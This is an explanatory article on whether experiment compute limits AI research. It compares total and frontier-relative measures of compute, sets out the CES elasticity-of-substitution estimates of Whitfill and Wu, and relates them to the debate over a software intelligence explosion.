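# Total or frontier-relative experiment compute: which one limits AI research?

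## What are the two ways of measuring compute for AI experiments?

AI research depends on two main inputs. Researchers, human or automated, supply ideas and judgement, and computers run the experiments that show which ideas work. The second input is usually called compute, meaning the amount of arithmetic the computers perform. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Economists have long asked how far a producer can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. For AI, this means asking how much faster a laboratory's research would go if it had many more researchers but no more chips.

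Compute for AI experiments can be measured as the total amount a laboratory uses for research, or as the number of experiments that amount allows at close to the size of the laboratory's largest model. People disagree widely about how much compute limits AI research, and much of the difference comes from which measure they use. The question has some urgency because AI systems now do part of the research themselves. Automated researchers could multiply very quickly, while the supply of chips can grow only as fast as factories increase production.

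### What a laboratory does with its compute

An AI experiment is a computer run done to learn something. To test whether a change to a model's design helps, a team might train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare them. It might also train a series of increasingly large models to see how performance grows with compute. Some experiments help a laboratory prepare to train a particular large model. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, separates these "derisking runs" from the final training run, which produces the version the company releases. After the release, the company also needs compute to run the model for users, which is called inference.

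Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The remaining $4.5 billion or so went to scaling experiments, generating synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. All of this remainder counts as experiment compute, although generating synthetic data is an experiment only in a loose sense.

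Laboratories disclose little about how they divide compute between research and training, and the available figures conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale relied on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies closer to nine dollars on research for every one on training. The two figures may use different definitions of research and training, but the gap is too wide to treat any single split as settled.

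### The total measure and the frontier-relative measure

The total measure is the absolute amount of experiment compute, in FLOP. The frontier-relative measure is that amount divided by the compute used in the largest training run.

Suppose a laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP a year for experiments, and its largest training run also takes 10^26 FLOP. A near-frontier experiment is a research run whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training run, say 1%. Each one takes 10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory can run a hundred a year. If the experiment budget and the largest run both grow tenfold, the total measure also rises tenfold. But each near-frontier experiment now takes 10^25 FLOP, so the laboratory can still run only a hundred a year, and the frontier-relative measure is unchanged.

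The right measure depends on what the researchers need to find out. If runs of the old size can still answer all their questions, they can now do a thousand of them a year, and total compute is a good measure of their capacity. If designs that work in small models often fail in large ones, they have to test at the new size, and the tenfold expansion gives them no extra experiments. The size of a useful experiment could also grow along with the largest model but more slowly, which would put them between these two cases.

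Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K / T

where K is experiment compute, T is training compute and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. With K equal to T, a laboratory can repeat its frontier run once. If its researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and they can do a thousand experiments. The particular value of x makes no difference to how E grows, provided that it stays constant, and so nothing hangs on the choice of 1% in the example above. A rising x would be another matter. Researchers who learned to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the frontier would gain experiments even with K / T unchanged.

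Better algorithms do not raise the ratio either. Whitfill and Wu point out that an improvement that gets more out of each FLOP benefits the experiments and the large training run equally, so the two gains cancel.

Real labs do not scale experiments and training runs together as neatly as the invented lab does. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If most of that increase went to experiments, both measures rose. The frontier-relative measure rose as fast as the total if the divisor is the largest run to date, and faster if it is the newest flagship model's run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Whether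 its researchers can now run more near-frontier experiments than before depends on how much of the money goes to serving users and how large the largest run has become.

### Substitutes, complements and the CES function

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory wants to produce the same research at the lowest cost. If σ = 2, it quadruples its compute per researcher. If σ = 0.5, it raises compute per researcher by only about 41%, because compute can't easily replace researchers. If σ = 0, it doesn't change the ratio, because the research requires the two inputs in fixed proportions.

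Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if σ is below 1. With complements, a fixed amount of one input caps how much output can grow by adding more of the other, while with substitutes there is no cap. For example, delivery vans and drivers are strong complements, so a firm with ten vans gains very little from its hundredth driver.

The standard formula with this property is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which σ is the same at every ratio of the inputs:

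F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort from compute K and labour L, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. Some authors report σ and others report ρ. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1, and a σ of 2 to a ρ of 0.5. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ · L^(1−γ). Compute and labour are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive.

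The table holds compute at 1, sets γ to one half, and lets labour grow.

| Labour (L) | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column of results, a thousandfold increase in labour does not quite double research effort, and adding even more labour would never double it. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ) · K, a fixed multiple of compute. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the same increase in labour raises effort about 32-fold, with diminishing returns but no ceiling.

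The two measures of compute enter at the first slot of this function. Under the total measure, K goes in as it stands. Under the frontier-relative measure, E takes its place. Whitfill and Wu then let research effort drive the improvement of algorithms:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The exponent φ describes whether further improvements become easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a scale constant. Only F differs between the two measures.

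### Why fixed compute might stop a software intelligence explosion

The dispute over the two measures grew out of a forecast, stated most fully in Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development. Such systems would improve AI software, which would make them more productive at improving it further. If this loop keeps accelerating progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

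The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, so progress keeps accelerating.

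The toy model includes researchers but no experiments, which is a large omission. Machine learning researchers mostly cannot tell which ideas will work without testing them, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only so many tests at once. A thousand times as many researchers could choose their tests more carefully and waste less compute on each, but past some point they would be waiting for the same machines. Each new discovery also takes more testing as the easy ones run out. Eth and Davidson accept that the limit on parallel experiments is one of two major obstacles to an explosion (the other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models), although they think plausible workarounds exist.

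In a CES function, whether fixed compute caps research effort or only slows its growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are complements (σ < 1), fixed compute caps research effort however many automated researchers there are.

### Where the dispute came from

Earlier economic work on AI research mostly measured compute as an absolute stock, as economists do with other capital. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used data on 151 deep learning models from 2012 to 2021 to estimate how new ideas in computer vision depend on computing capital and researchers' skill. They concluded that a competitive research sector built on deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. They were studying economic growth, so they did not need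 to ask whether a unit of compute yields fewer useful experiments as models grow.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* contains a caveat that first hinted at the later dispute. Its model uses research effort as the only input, but the post warns that experiments probably matter a good deal too, and that the compute they require might not fall much as software improves elsewhere. In that case, the post says, the simple model would overstate the prospects of an explosion.

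Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* developed the caveat into a full objection. Epoch AI argues that research needs both insight and experimental data, and that if the two are complements, research on a fixed stock of compute can accelerate only until compute becomes the bottleneck. As circumstantial evidence, it cites the growth of experiment compute and software efficiency in AI, which have both been increasing about three to four times a year, faster than in other software fields. How soon the bottleneck arrives depends on σ, but Epoch AI concedes that there was "no good estimate" of it. It therefore borrowed a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing and judged it low enough to stop an explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

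That value comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which used data on individual plants to build an estimate for the whole manufacturing sector. The estimate covers both substitution within plants and shifts in production between plants that use more machinery and plants that use less. The published version of the paper (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which would make the bottleneck slightly tighter if it applied to AI. But there is little reason to expect researchers and chips in a laboratory to relate in the same way as workers and machines in a factory, and Epoch AI offered the 2014 value only as one example from a part of the economy where data exist.

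Davidson answered in April 2025 with Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, labelled a rough research note. He doubted that the borrowed σ of 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, would carry over from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two to a scenario where it varies by several orders of magnitude. He also questioned how the objection defined the input. Compute matters because it lets researchers run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Software progress would then increase the number of experiments along with the number of automated researchers, so the input that the objection assumed was fixed would grow.

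Davidson also noted that a sceptic might reply that perhaps only near-frontier experiments count, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of these. He was not persuaded. He thought that researchers might extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of frontier compute, and that the history of the past decade was evidence against the sceptic. His discussion of this objection made the choice of measure explicit, since both sides could agree that experiments are the scarce input but disagree about which ones to count.

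In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu applied both measures to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They began with the total measure, which implies that a laboratory's need for compute per researcher does not depend on the size of its models. They doubted this, so they added the frontier-relative measure. They found that labour and compute were substitutes under the total measure and strong complements under the frontier-relative measure, and wrote that it was not obvious which specification was correct.

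## Why do the same data give opposite answers under the two measures?

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the kind of figures outsiders can observe at least roughly, such as how many people a laboratory employs, how much compute it uses and what each costs. They used these because outsiders cannot observe how much faster a laboratory's research would go with twice as many researchers. If a laboratory buys its research as cheaply as it can, how it adjusts its mix of researchers and compute when prices change shows how easily one can replace the other.

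The price of compute moved in opposite directions under the two measures. Between 2014 and 2024, a FLOP became far cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, but a near-frontier experiment became far more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. Laboratories' spending on compute also rose relative to wages. Economists infer that an input is a good substitute for others if spending on it rises while its price falls, as with total compute, but that buyers cannot easily do without it if spending rises along with its price, as with near-frontier experiments.

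### How purchases reveal σ

A laboratory decides how large a model to train, how many users to serve, how much research to do and how to do it. Whitfill and Wu take the first three decisions as given and ask how a laboratory can get the required amount of research effort at the lowest cost.

Let H be the number of human researchers, w the wage of each, K the experiment compute and r the price of a unit of compute. The laboratory minimises its research bill,

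wH + rK

while keeping research effort, F(K, H), at the required level. F is the CES function described earlier. H takes the place of total labour L because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, an assumption they consider borderline for 2024.

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on wages. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and come out ahead. With a CES function, this condition works out as

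K/H = [γ/(1 − γ) · w/r]^σ

where γ is the weight of compute in the function. Taking logarithms gives the equation for the total measure:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The final term is a constant, so plotting the logarithm of compute per researcher against the logarithm of w/r gives a straight line with slope σ. Besiroglu and colleagues had already used similar reasoning to check their assumption that σ equals 1. They replaced the Cobb–Douglas function with a CES function and related σ to the share of research spending that goes to compute.

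For the frontier-relative measure, the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T, replaces K in the function. As before, T is training compute and x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs, so each experiment uses T/x of compute and costs rT/x. The cheapest mix satisfies the same condition as before, with the number of experiments and their price in place of the amount of compute and its price:

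E/H = [γ/(1 − γ) · wx/(rT)]^σ

Substituting x · K/T for E and rearranging gives an equation for compute per researcher that can go beside the earlier one:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) − (1 − σ) ln x

The new variable is ln T. If σ is 1, its coefficient is zero, and the size of the training run has no effect on the best mix of compute and researchers. If σ is 0, prices have no effect, and compute per researcher must grow in proportion to training compute, because each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments and each experiment grows with the training run.

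The extrapolation gain x appears only in the last term, so a constant x shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. A changing x would be a problem because the last term would drift over the years along with prices and training compute, and the regression has no separate variable to account for it.

### The data and the two estimates

Whitfill and Wu collected annual figures for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with prices and wages in 2023 dollars. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, although the listed periods add up to only 25.

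| Quantity | Where the figures come from | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount (H) | PitchBook, a database of companies | Includes staff outside research |
| Wages (w) | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Treats salary as 40% of total pay where accounts are missing |
| Price of compute (r) | Epoch AI's data on GPU rental rates | Involves guesses about which chips each firm used |
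| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's database of notable models | Repeats the previous year's figure if a firm released no major model |
| Experiment compute (K) | One third of training compute | Applies a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every firm and year |

A constant proportional error in these figures would matter little. If researchers always made up half of each firm's staff, for example, the headcount would be double the number of researchers every year, and taking logarithms would turn that into a shift in the intercept alone. Errors that change over time could alter the slope. For instance, a firm that hired a large sales team after launching a popular product would appear to have added researchers.

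The training figure also differs slightly from the definition of the frontier-relative measure, because Whitfill and Wu add up the compute for all the models a firm trained in a year instead of taking only the largest run. The total and the largest run grow at the same rate if the largest run is a constant share of the total.

They then estimated both equations by regression, with a separate intercept for each firm. These intercepts, known as firm fixed effects, remove permanent differences between firms, such as any lasting gap in compute per employee between DeepMind and DeepSeek. The slopes therefore come from changes within each firm over time.

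| | Total measure | Frontier-relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, clustered by firm | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo standard error | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

A σ of 2.58 means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per researcher. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could make up much of the shortfall by adding researchers.

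The model does not allow a negative σ, which would mean that a laboratory trying to save money ran more experiments per researcher when the price of experiments rose. But the estimate of −0.10 is well within one standard error of zero, and Whitfill and Wu interpret it as a sign that σ is about zero. If σ is exactly zero, additional researchers contribute nothing once near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

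The gap between the estimates is too wide to be ordinary statistical noise. Even with the larger Monte Carlo standard errors, which account for uncertainty in the underlying data, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 under the total measure and from −0.9 to 0.7 under the frontier-relative one. Most of the robustness checks also put the two estimates on opposite sides of 1.

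### Compute gets cheaper while experiments get more expensive

Whitfill and Wu attribute the reversal to prices, and their explanation is easiest to follow in terms of spending. Multiplying the condition for the cheapest mix by r/w gives the compute bill divided by the wage bill:

rK/(wH) = c · (w/r)^(σ − 1)

where c is a constant. In the earlier example, where wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a σ of 2 quadrupled its compute per researcher, so its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill. With a σ of 0.5 it bought only about 41% more, so the ratio of the two bills falls by almost 30%. With a σ of 1 the ratio stays the same. Spending on a cheaper input therefore grows relative to wages only if σ is above 1.

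If the price rises instead and σ is below 1, the buyer cuts back by less than the price rises, so the bill grows. For example, some households' heating bills go up when gas becomes more expensive because they have no easy replacement for it.

A laboratory's compute bill is the same under both measures. The number of near-frontier experiments times the price of each is (x · K/T) · (rT/x) = rK, which is what the laboratory pays for its experiment compute. Both measures therefore show the same growth in spending, and they differ only in whether the price of what the laboratory buys fell or rose.

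The price of a FLOP has fallen steeply, while wages have not. Epoch AI (2026) found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a given amount of performance has become about a third cheaper each year. Epoch AI also found that NVIDIA's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 from 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times more cost-effective.

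The price of a near-frontier experiment has risen with the cost of frontier training. An experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest run costs 1% as much as that run, and training costs have grown quickly despite cheaper chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training large models has grown 2.4 times a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the growth at 2.5 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. That estimate is based on cloud rental prices, the kind Whitfill and Wu use. At 2.5 times a year, the cost rises about 1,500-fold in eight years.

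According to Epoch AI, GNMT, a 2016 translation model, cost about $200,000 to train. An experiment at 1% of its size would therefore have cost around $2,000. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so an experiment at 1% of their size costs millions. Researchers' pay has also risen, but not a thousandfold.

Compute's growing share of research budgets offers another way to see the disagreement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a firm minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input would raise research effort. Even if firms choose imperfectly, the shares still reflect what their managers believe about the value of each input. A growing compute share therefore suggests that an additional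 1% of compute has become more valuable to laboratories, compared with an additional 1% of labour.

Under the total measure, compute gained importance while compute per researcher was rising. That can only happen if compute can take over work from researchers, which makes the two inputs substitutes. Under the frontier-relative measure, compute gained importance while the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher was falling, which makes compute a bottleneck and the two inputs complements.

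A laboratory has little control over the price of a FLOP, but it decides how large its training runs will be, and training a larger model makes its near-frontier experiments more expensive. Whitfill and Wu treat the size of the run as already decided when the laboratory chooses how to do its research. This simplification is reasonable if competition or customers dictate the size of the model, but less convincing if the laboratory chooses a smaller model partly to keep its experiments affordable.

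### An example with round numbers

In this invented example, a laboratory starts with 100 researchers and has 1,000 some years later. Over that time, its compute per researcher grows 100-fold, the price of a FLOP relative to wages falls to a tenth, and its largest training run grows 1,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest run.

| | At the start | Some years later | Change |
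|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 | × 10 |
| Experiment compute (FLOP a year) | 10^22 | 10^25 | × 1,000 |
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 10^22 | 10^25 | × 1,000 |
| FLOP that one researcher's annual wage buys | 10^20 | 10^21 | × 10 |
| Experiment compute per researcher (FLOP a year) | 10^20 | 10^22 | × 100 |
| Near-frontier experiments a year | 100 | 100 | × 1 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 1 | 0.1 | ÷ 10 |
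| Price of a near-frontier experiment (in annual wages) | 1 | 100 | × 100 |
| Compute bill divided by wage bill | 1 | 10 | × 10 |

Under the total measure, compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory responded by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2 under this measure, so researchers and compute are substitutes.

Under the frontier-relative measure, experiments became 100 times more expensive relative to wages, but the laboratory cut the number per researcher only tenfold. Since 10 is the square root of 100, σ is 0.5, which makes researchers and experiments complements.

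Both economists' arithmetic is correct, and each value of σ exactly fits everything in the table, including the tenfold growth in the compute bill relative to wages. They disagree about what the laboratory's researchers needed the compute for, and more accurate accounts from the laboratory would not settle that.

The second answer also depends on x staying at 100. Suppose instead that the researchers learned to extrapolate better, so that by the end they could learn as much from an experiment at 0.1% of the largest run as they once did from one at 1%. The price of an experiment would then have risen only tenfold, and the number per researcher would have stayed the same, which gives a σ of 0. If experiments at 0.01% were enough, the price would not have changed, yet each researcher would be running ten times as many. Prices alone could not account for that increase, whatever the value of σ.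 If a useful experiment had stayed at its original size of 10^20 FLOP, the calculation would be the same as under the total measure, and σ would be 2 again. So an assumption about experiment size that lies between the two measures can give a σ outside the range between the two estimates.

### When the two measures have to disagree

The same calculation works for any steady rates of growth. Let k be the growth rate of compute per researcher, p the rate at which compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and t the growth rate of the largest training run. These are logarithmic growth rates, which add up when the quantities multiply. Under the total measure,

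σ = k/p

Under the frontier-relative measure, the number of experiments per researcher falls at the rate t − k, and the price of an experiment relative to wages rises at the rate t − p. Dividing one by the other gives

σ = (t − k)/(t − p)

In the example, counting in powers of ten, k is 2, p is 1 and t is 3, which gives 2 and 0.5 as before. The distance of each answer from 1 is more informative than the answers themselves:

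- Total measure: σ − 1 = (k − p)/p
- Frontier-relative measure: 1 − σ = (k − p)/(t − p)

Both fractions have the numerator k − p, which is how fast the compute bill grows relative to the wage bill. For the total measure, the denominator is the rate at which a FLOP becomes cheaper. For the frontier-relative measure, it is the rate at which a near-frontier experiment becomes more expensive. Both denominators are positive as long as compute is getting cheaper relative to wages and training runs are growing faster than compute is getting cheaper. In that case, if the compute bill grows faster than the wage bill (k > p), σ must be above 1 under the total measure and below 1 under the frontier-relative measure.

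This applies to any laboratory whose costs follow these trends, whatever its research is really like. If the two bills grow at the same rate, both measures give a σ of 1. If the wage bill grows faster, labour and compute instead look like complements under the total measure and substitutes under the frontier-relative one.

The formulas also link the two published estimates. Eliminating k gives

σ (total) = σ (frontier-relative) + [1 − σ (frontier-relative)] · t/p

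With estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, t/p must be about 2.4, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would have accompanied a rise of about 2.4% in training compute. This holds only if the coefficient on ln T in the regression is close to 1 − σ, as the theory requires, and Whitfill and Wu do not report that coefficient in their results tables. If the frontier-relative measure is right, the 2.58 mostly reflects the growth of training runs, which forced laboratories to buy more compute for each researcher. If the total measure is right, laboratories bought more because compute became cheaper, which also let them train larger models. In that case, controlling for training compute risks removing part of the response to price that the regression is meant to measure.

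If prices and training compute had both changed at constant rates, their logarithms would be straight lines over time, and no regression could show which of them had driven the growth in compute per researcher. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends on the years in which one or the other departed from its trend, and the 27 firm-years of data include few of those. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the earlier findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute increases with training compute.

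More recent figures make it less certain that the compute bill is still growing faster than the wage bill. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, headcount at leading laboratories two- to threefold, and training compute four- to fivefold. If experiment compute grows as fast as the number of chips, and each unit becomes a third cheaper every year, the compute bill grows about 2.2-fold a year. If wages are constant, the wage bill grows two- to threefold a year, as headcount does, so the compute bill could be growing either faster or slower than the wage bill.

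The table shows what the formulas give at each end of that range, with training compute growing 4.5 times a year.

| Growth in headcount | σ under the total measure | σ under the frontier-relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 times a year | 0.2 | 1.3 |

If headcount doubles each year, the two estimates of σ fall on the same sides of 1 as in Whitfill and Wu's panel, although much closer together, and if it triples, they switch sides. These estimates are too crude to take seriously because the growth rates cover different periods, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and growth in the number of chips may be a poor guide to growth in experiment compute. But they show that the result depends heavily on how laboratories divide their research spending between people and compute. Cunningham and colleagues count this division among the biggest unknowns that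 better data from the companies could resolve.

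## Can the existing estimates show which measure is right?

Whitfill and Wu ran two regressions that differ only in whether they control for training compute, ln T. If the total measure is right, the size of the largest training run has no effect on the best mix of researchers and compute, so adding ln T should leave the estimate of σ unchanged. Instead, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to −0.10.

When they first presented the results, the two economists said that if they had to pick one measure, they would choose the frontier-relative one for this reason. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck in an intelligence explosion. But they called the reasoning "far from airtight", because if both models are wrong, adding a control can make an estimate worse. Their paper keeps the argument but states no preference, and it gives the relatively better data behind the total measure as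 a reason to favour that measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites them for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

Adding a control is not a sensible test here, because the control and the variable it helps to explain do not come from separate measurements.

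### Why the number of experiments never changes in the data

Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at one third of training compute for every firm and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments, x · K/T, is always x/3. They acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes one of the two inputs has been constant, and that the frontier-relative estimate "could be badly wrong" if K/T has changed a lot.

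Two lines of algebra show what is left to estimate. Putting K = T/3 into the frontier-relative equation gives

ln T − ln H = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

ln H = σ ln(rT/w) + constant

Experiment compute no longer appears in the equation. Apart from a constant factor, rT/w is the price of a near-frontier experiment in annual wages, so σ now depends only on how much headcount rose as experiments became more expensive. A laboratory that wanted more researchers but couldn't hire them quickly enough would produce the same estimate as one that had no use for them.

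The actual regression is slightly less restrictive, because it does not force the coefficient on ln T to equal 1 − σ. But ln T is also part of the left-hand side, so regressing ln H on the same two variables and reversing the sign of the price coefficient would produce exactly the same σ. The estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, a firm's headcount hardly varied with the price of labour relative to compute. Having ln T on both sides also helps to explain why the frontier-relative regression fits so well, with an R² of 0.98.

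A σ of zero or below is hard to reconcile with the second line of algebra. Headcount grew while experiments became more expensive, so σ should be positive. With the growth rates from the previous section (each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold and a unit of compute becomes a third cheaper), σ would be about 0.6 if headcount doubles each year and about 1 if it triples. Those rates are rough, but even so, the regression could only produce −0.10 by giving ln T a coefficient that conflicts with the theory behind the equation.

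The constant ratio also undermines the argument for preferring the frontier-relative measure. Suppose the total measure is right, but the database of models misses one of a firm's large training runs. The firm's recorded training compute will be too low that year, and so will its experiment compute, which is a third of the same figure. Compute per researcher and training compute will then dip together in the data, so the regression will give ln T a positive coefficient. Because training runs grew over the same years in which compute became cheaper, this will mostly reduce the effect attributed to price, which lowers the estimate of σ. A correct model could therefore fail the test because of errors in the training figures.

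Those errors may be large. One reader of the early results calculated that the method gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of research compute in 2024, worth roughly $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. The economists replied that such an error does not affect the slope if it is unrelated to prices. That is correct, but the error would be related to prices if the gap between recorded and actual experiment compute widened over the years, because compute was getting cheaper at the same time.

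### A scale exponent between the two measures

A small change to the formula for the number of experiments allows for useful experiments that grow more slowly than the largest training run:

E = x · K / T^δ

The scale exponent, δ, describes how fast the size of a useful experiment grows with the largest run. The formula gives the total measure if δ is 0, where the size stays the same, and the frontier-relative measure if δ is 1, where the size grows in proportion to the largest run. If δ is 0.5, useful experiments become 10 times bigger when the largest run becomes 100 times bigger. When δ is below 1, researchers extrapolate from a shrinking fraction of the frontier as models grow, which is equivalent to letting x, the gain from extrapolation, rise.

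The following derivation is an illustration, and not part of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. Each experiment now costs rT^δ/x, and the condition for the cheapest mix becomes

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + δ(1 − σ) ln T + constant

The coefficient on the price term is σ whatever the value of δ, so with sound data a single regression could estimate both σ and δ. If σ came out at 0.4 and the coefficient on ln T at 0.3, δ would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If σ were above 1, the coefficient on ln T would be negative for any positive δ, because larger training runs would make experiments more expensive and the laboratory would switch to using more researchers. This method fails only if σ is 1, because the coefficient on ln T is then zero for every δ.

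If the data were sound, −0.10 would therefore be the estimate of σ under either measure, not just the frontier-relative one. The coefficient on ln T would then show which measure was closer to the truth.

Even if the published tables included that coefficient, it would not reveal δ in this dataset. Setting K to T/3 turns the equation into

ln H = [1 − δ(1 − σ)] ln T − σ ln(w/r) + constant

and δ then depends on how headcount grew with training compute. Suppose σ is zero and a laboratory's headcount rises about 5% for every 10% increase in training compute. The regression would give a δ of 0.5, whether the researchers had spent those years testing ideas on tiny models or on models close to the largest size. To learn about the size of useful experiments, economists need figures for experiment compute that do not come from the training figures.

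An intermediate measure need not give an intermediate σ, as the earlier invented example showed. The table works through that example for a range of δ values.

| δ | Size of a useful experiment | Experiments per researcher | Price of an experiment in wages | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 100 | ÷ 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | × 4 | × 25 | ÷ 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.33 | × 10 | × 10 | × 1 | No value fits |
| 0.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | No value fits |
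| 0.67 | × 100 | × 1 | × 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | × 250 | ÷ 2.5 | × 25 | 0.3 |
| 1 | × 1,000 | ÷ 10 | × 100 | 0.5 |

As δ rises from 0 towards a third, researchers and compute look like even better substitutes. From a third to two thirds, no possible value of σ fits, because the laboratory ran more experiments per researcher even though experiments had not become cheaper. Above two thirds, the inputs are complements, and they are closest to perfect complements just above two thirds. Good data on costs could therefore rule out some intermediate values of δ without ruling out either of the original measures.

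### What the robustness checks add

Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis with different samples and different prices. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Firm-years | Total measure | Frontier-relative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
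| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Instrumented wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The estimates barely change without the data from 2024, when AI systems may already have been doing some of the research. They also barely change when the data come only from DeepMind, which has the best wage data. This suggests that poor wage figures for the other firms did not create the gap between the two measures.

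Both estimates are weaker for the years since 2020, which are the most relevant to how laboratories work now. Under the total measure, σ is less than one standard error above 1, so the evidence for substitutes is weak. Under the frontier-relative measure, σ becomes more negative, and the model does not allow negative values. That could be chance, but one might also expect it if the equation were wrong.

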